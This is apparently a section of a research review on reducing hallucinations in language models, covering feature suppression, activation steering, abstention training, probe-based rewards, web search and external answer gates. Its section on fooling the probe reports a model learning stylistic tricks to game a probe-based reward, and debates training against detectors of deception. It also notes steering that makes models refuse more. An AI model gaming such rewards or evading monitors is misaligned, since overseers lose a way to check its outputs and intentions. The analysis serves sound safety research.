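In *From Noise to Narrative* (2025), Suresh, Joseph and colleagues at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, tried to reduce hallucinations by switching off a handful of a model's features. They had Gemma 2B-IT, a small open-weight model, summarise 1,006 articles, and a second model scored each summary from 0 (faithful to the article) to 1 (completely hallucinated). They used sparse autoencoders to list the features active while Gemma read each article, then fitted a linear model to predict the score from those features. Features from layer 11 predicted the scores best, explaining about 27% of the variation.

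They then chose the ten features, out of 16,384, that mattered most to the prediction. While Gemma wrote its summaries again, they set these ten to zero in layer 11 and left the rest of the layer's activity unchanged. The average score of the 252 worst-scoring summaries fell from 0.91 to 0.72.

Mila's *Why AI Models Hallucinate and How to Fix Them*, an article for the public, calls such features "culprit" concepts and describes the method as ready for deployment. The paper calls it "a primitive mechanism", which fits the evidence better. A summary ends up in the worst quarter partly by bad luck, so almost any change that makes the model write a new one would tend to lower the average. Suppressing ten random features would show how much of the drop comes from this effect, but the published comparison is only with the unmodified model. The formula that ranks the features also squares their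 weights, so it can select a feature that predicts faithful summaries as easily as one that predicts hallucinated ones.

Suresh and colleagues explain hallucination as a tendency to impose meaning on unclear input. When they shuffled the words of a text, a small language model activated up to 81 more features on average in one of its middle layers. But the words in the articles that Gemma summarised were in normal order, so something else must explain why it added false details.

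### What else does steering change?

Instead of suppressing features, researchers can add a direction to the model's activity, as Ferrando and colleagues did with their unknown-name feature. A common way to find the direction is to collect pairs of answers to the same prompts, one of which hallucinates and one of which does not, and average the difference between the internal vectors:

v = average of (h⁺ − h⁻)

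Here h⁺ and h⁻ are the vectors for the hallucinated and the honest answer. Adding v to the residual stream should make the model hallucinate more, and subtracting it should make the model hallucinate less.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested this method on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, including hallucination. When the models chose between two given answers to TruthfulQA questions, steering moved them in the intended direction in seven of eight cases, but it failed when they wrote freely. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did not know how Raj had steered each model, scored the free replies for hallucination from 0 to 4. The average score was 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 with steering, whether Raj steered towards hallucination or away from it.

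Steering also affected unrelated abilities. Raj chose steering strengths that lowered the models' scores by no more than 3 percentage points on three general tests. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems he had not used to choose the strengths, accuracy still fell by an average of 10 points across the seven behaviours. The individual results are noisy because Raj tested each setting on only 64 problems, and chance could explain 42 of the 56 results.

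A more specific side effect is that models refuse to answer more often. "I have no comment" is never false, so a model can become more truthful by always saying it. *IDEEA* (2026) calls this the refusal trap. When researchers used an older method to steer Llama 2 7B towards truthfulness, refusals rose to 31% of its answers.

Researchers are working on both problems. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) proposes a method that looks for the least disruptive change that still has the desired effect. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affects the others. It found that these side effects are widespread but largely predictable, though the similarity between two directions, the obvious predictor, explained at most 23% of them.

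### Training a model to abstain

Developers can avoid intervening on every reply by training the effect of steering into the model's weights. Yang, Qiu and colleagues at Meta did this in *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025). They asked a model each question ten times and labelled the question known if at least seven answers were right and unknown if at least seven were wrong. They calculated the average internal vector for each group and the direction from one average to the other. Then they trained part of a single layer to push the vectors for unknown questions further in the "unknown" direction and those for known questions the opposite way.

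Yang and colleagues also trained the model to abstain with three standard methods that don't require looking at its internals. Supervised fine-tuning imitates example answers, DPO learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question. The table shows the results on trivia questions from a source not used in training. The hallucination rate here is the share of unknown questions that the model tried to answer.

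| Method | Hallucination rate | Known questions declined | Accuracy on known questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 50.7% | 7.9% | 95.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 35.4% | 15.1% | 90.3% |
| DPO | 33.8% | 16.3% | 88.1% |
| GRPO | 33.1% | 18.1% | 87.3% |
| CASAL | 32.4% | 11.7% | 90.1% |

All four methods reduced hallucination by about the same amount, but CASAL declined fewer of the questions that the model could answer than the other methods did. It needed only 640 training examples to match what they achieved with 12,800, and it used about a thirtieth of the computation per token.

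Yang and colleagues write that CASAL doesn't degrade performance on known questions, but the table shows some loss. The last two columns add up to more than 100% in the first row, so accuracy apparently covers only the questions the model attempted. If so, the share of known questions it answered correctly fell from about 88% to 80% with CASAL, and to between 71% and 77% with the other methods.

They also report that training a model on trivia lowered its hallucination rate from 50.7% to 11.7% on a different set of questions, about entities such as films and cities. The starting figure is doubtful because it and the accuracy next to it are identical to the trivia figures in the table above. GRPO, an ordinary reinforcement learning method, reached 12.8% on the same questions, so it transferred almost as well. This comparison doesn't depend on the starting figure.

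These results suggest that knowing a model's internals makes abstention training more efficient and a little more precise, but they don't suggest that the training requires this knowledge. The labels came from checking the model's answers, which any developer can do without looking inside the model. A reward based on the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues could use the same checks.

### A probe as the reward

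Abstention is a crude remedy when a long answer contains one wrong date. It is better to correct or withdraw the date, but training a model to do this requires checking a huge number of claims. Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire used probes to check them.

They first had Gemini 2.5 Pro use web search to check claims by Gemma 3 12B, and trained their two detection probes on the results. When these probes flag a claim, the system asks Gemma, in a separate context, to write a short passage that keeps, corrects or retracts it. Two further probes estimate whether a correction or retraction resolves the error. The reward is the probe's score multiplied by the original Gemma's ratings of whether the passage is readable and on topic. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model to earn higher rewards.

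The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Suppose the original model makes 100 false claims. The reduction consists of three parts:

- The trained model makes 10 fewer false claims even without monitoring.
- Another 35 disappear because the system inserts corrections into the answer as the model writes, which affects what it writes next.
- The corrections and retractions resolve a net 13 of the claims that remain.

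Only the first part is a lasting change in how the model writes. The rest requires running the probes alongside the model, and the 58% also depends on generating 32 versions of each correction and using the probes to choose one. Prasad and colleagues report that inserting corrections written by the untrained model prevents about 25 of the 100 false claims, so much of the largest part does not come from the reward training.

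The model made almost as many factual claims per answer after training (63.4) as before (63.6), so it did not reduce hallucinations simply by saying less. Its scores on ten standard tests hardly changed, except for a drop from 69.2% to 67.2% on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge. But the system caught only 56% of the model's hallucinations. Of these, it corrected 22%, retracted 36% and mishandled the remaining 42%.

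The main advantage is lower cost. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 on rewards for the first 300 training steps and estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000. They also used Gemini for the final evaluation, so errors that Gemini tends to overlook would go undetected in both training and evaluation.

### Can a model learn to fool the probe?

The LessWrong forum post *goodfire and training on interpretability* sets out the standard objection to this kind of training. If developers penalise a model whenever a detector finds something bad inside it, the model may learn to do the same thing in a way the detector misses. The hallucinations would continue, and developers could no longer use the detector to find them.

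One way this could happen is that the model changes its internal activity so that the probe no longer detects false claims. Prasad and colleagues guard against this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the new model's text, so the new model's own internal activity has no effect on its reward. After training, the same probes worked just as well on the new model's activity, which suggests that it still represented errors in much the same way.

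The model could also learn to write text that scores well on the probe without being more accurate, and a frozen copy doesn't prevent this. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford student project, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a probe on a 0.5-billion-parameter model that solves number puzzles. The probe distinguished right solutions from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.98. When they used it to choose the best of 16 solutions, accuracy rose from 55% to 67%. But when they made its score the training reward, accuracy fell by about 25 points, because the model learned stylistic features that the probe associated with right answers.

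Multiplying the probe's score by an exact check of the solution prevented the collapse, but a biography, unlike a number puzzle, can't be checked this way. Yeung and Ramaswamy also ran the reward experiment on a very small model and did not repeat it on their larger one.

Goodfire's model apparently avoided this outcome, because Gemini found fewer false claims when it checked the answers against the web. That is stronger evidence than a high score from the probes. But it comes from one model trained for about 360 steps, and Prasad and colleagues accept that further training could change the result.

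Critics also worry about how developers will later use such methods. In the discussion under another LessWrong post, *it is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, they argue that developers should keep interpretability as an independent test of whether a model is safe, which it can't be once they have trained against it. One commenter expects companies to use any method that works unless someone else proves that it is harmful.

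The post's author replies that researchers don't yet know how easily such training breaks a probe, and that they should find out. He is more worried about retraining the probe every hundred steps or so, which would repeatedly push the model towards activity that no probe can read. If the probe is instead kept frozen, researchers could probably train a new one afterwards. The objection is also weaker for hallucination than for deception, because a developer who loses a hallucination probe can still look up whether a date is right, but can't look up a model's hidden intentions.

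### Web search

A model that can look up a fact doesn't need to recall it. With web search, GPT-5 correctly answered about 95% of the questions in OpenAI's original SimpleQA, so short factual questions are now too easy to be a useful test of models that can search.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test with 950 opening questions about law, medicine, research papers and programming. A second model asks two follow-up questions, and the model under test has to cite a source for every factual claim. The grading system opens the cited sources, including PDFs, and checks whether each source exists as described and supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination, so the hallucination rate includes true statements with a bad citation. In programming, the test instead counts replies that use packages or functions that do not exist.

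The first column of figures averages all four fields, and the other two cover research questions only.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Faulty reference | Content not supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 53.8% | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking with search | 38.2% | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 30.2% | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Search nearly eliminated invented references but was less effective against unsupported content. In effect, it replaces the statute error from the beginning of this report with the contract error, where the model has a source and still misreports it. Some of the remaining errors occurred because the models could not open many of the papers they found and had to guess what was in them. With search, GPT-5.2's rate rose slightly on legal questions, from 33.5% to 35.6%, and Claude's rose on programming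 questions, from 25.7% to 29.0%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, so these rates are probably out of date.

Between 3% and 20% of the false references in a model's first reply reappeared later in the conversation. This may help explain why inserting corrections early in an answer helped Goodfire's system so much.

In a separate short-answer test, Fan and colleagues asked models about obscure artworks and papers and about invented ones. The models declined more often when the item was invented and hallucinated more when it was real, perhaps because the training text contained just enough about the real items to encourage a guess. A system that searches only when the model fails to recognise a name would miss many of these cases.

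### Checking answers from outside

A developer without access to a model's internals can still test whether its answers are stable. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, describes an external gate that calculates

S = 1 − (A + P + C) / 3

A is the share of three sampled answers that agree, P measures how similar the answer remains when the question is reworded, and C is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the supplied document. The gate blocks the answer if S is above 0.55. The complete system also instructs the model to abstain when it lacks evidence.

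Hintsanen tested it on 50 questions with three older OpenAI models. The table shows the share of all 50 questions that each model answered when it should have abstained.

| Model | No precautions | Instruction only | Gate only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

Hintsanen concludes that the two mechanisms complement each other, but the instruction produced almost all of the improvement. Adding the gate made no difference for the two better models. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the improvement from 6% to 4% amounts to a single question.

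The gate's main weakness is that a wrong answer can be stable. When two sources contradicted each other, GPT-4o consistently repeated one of them, and the gate let 7 of 10 such answers through. A model that always gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace would also pass the stability checks.

In a second test, the models answered 100 questions without any document, and every answer counted as an error, even if it was true. GPT-3.5 Turbo abstained 62 times when told to and 100 times with the gate. But a system that never answered would also score 100. Without a document, C is always zero, so even if all three answers agree, the gate blocks them unless P is at least 0.35. The gate would probably also block many correct answers from the model's own knowledge.

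### What could a new architecture add?

Steering, abstention training and probe rewards all rely on information that the transformer already computes. They work best when that information is reliable, as it is for subjects the model has learned little about. The information is much less useful when an error is based on a real association, since Cheang and colleagues found such errors hard to detect or remove through training. A new architecture could produce information that a standard transformer lacks, such as a reliable signal that its memory holds no birthplace for Obama even though it holds the city where he worked.

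Search can supply the missing birthplace, but the model still has to use the source correctly. If the unsupported claims in HalluHard occur because attention picks out the wrong passage, a better attention mechanism could help where more searching does not. Researchers would first have to separate these errors from errors caused by the model never opening the source.

A new design also has to do more than make a model cautious, since cheap training already does that. To find out at full scale whether it does, a company would have to train a leading model again. The leading companies don't publish their costs, but a common rule of thumb gives a rough idea:

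training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

Training a hypothetical model that uses 100 billion parameters per token on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would need about 8.3 million hours, which would cost about $17 million at $2 an hour. A fair comparison needs a second run with the old design, bringing the total to about $33 million before any post-training or failed attempts. With the same assumptions, a run with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens would cost less than $1,000, but an advantage at that size might disappear in a larger model that stores more facts in its weights.

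The extra cost is lower for a company that already plans to train a new model, because it would pay for most of the computation anyway. The main drawback of including a new component is then the risk that it makes the model worse. DeepSeek took that risk with Engram after testing it in smaller models. For a company that only wants to correct an existing model, the few thousand dollars that Goodfire spent on rewards are the more relevant comparison.
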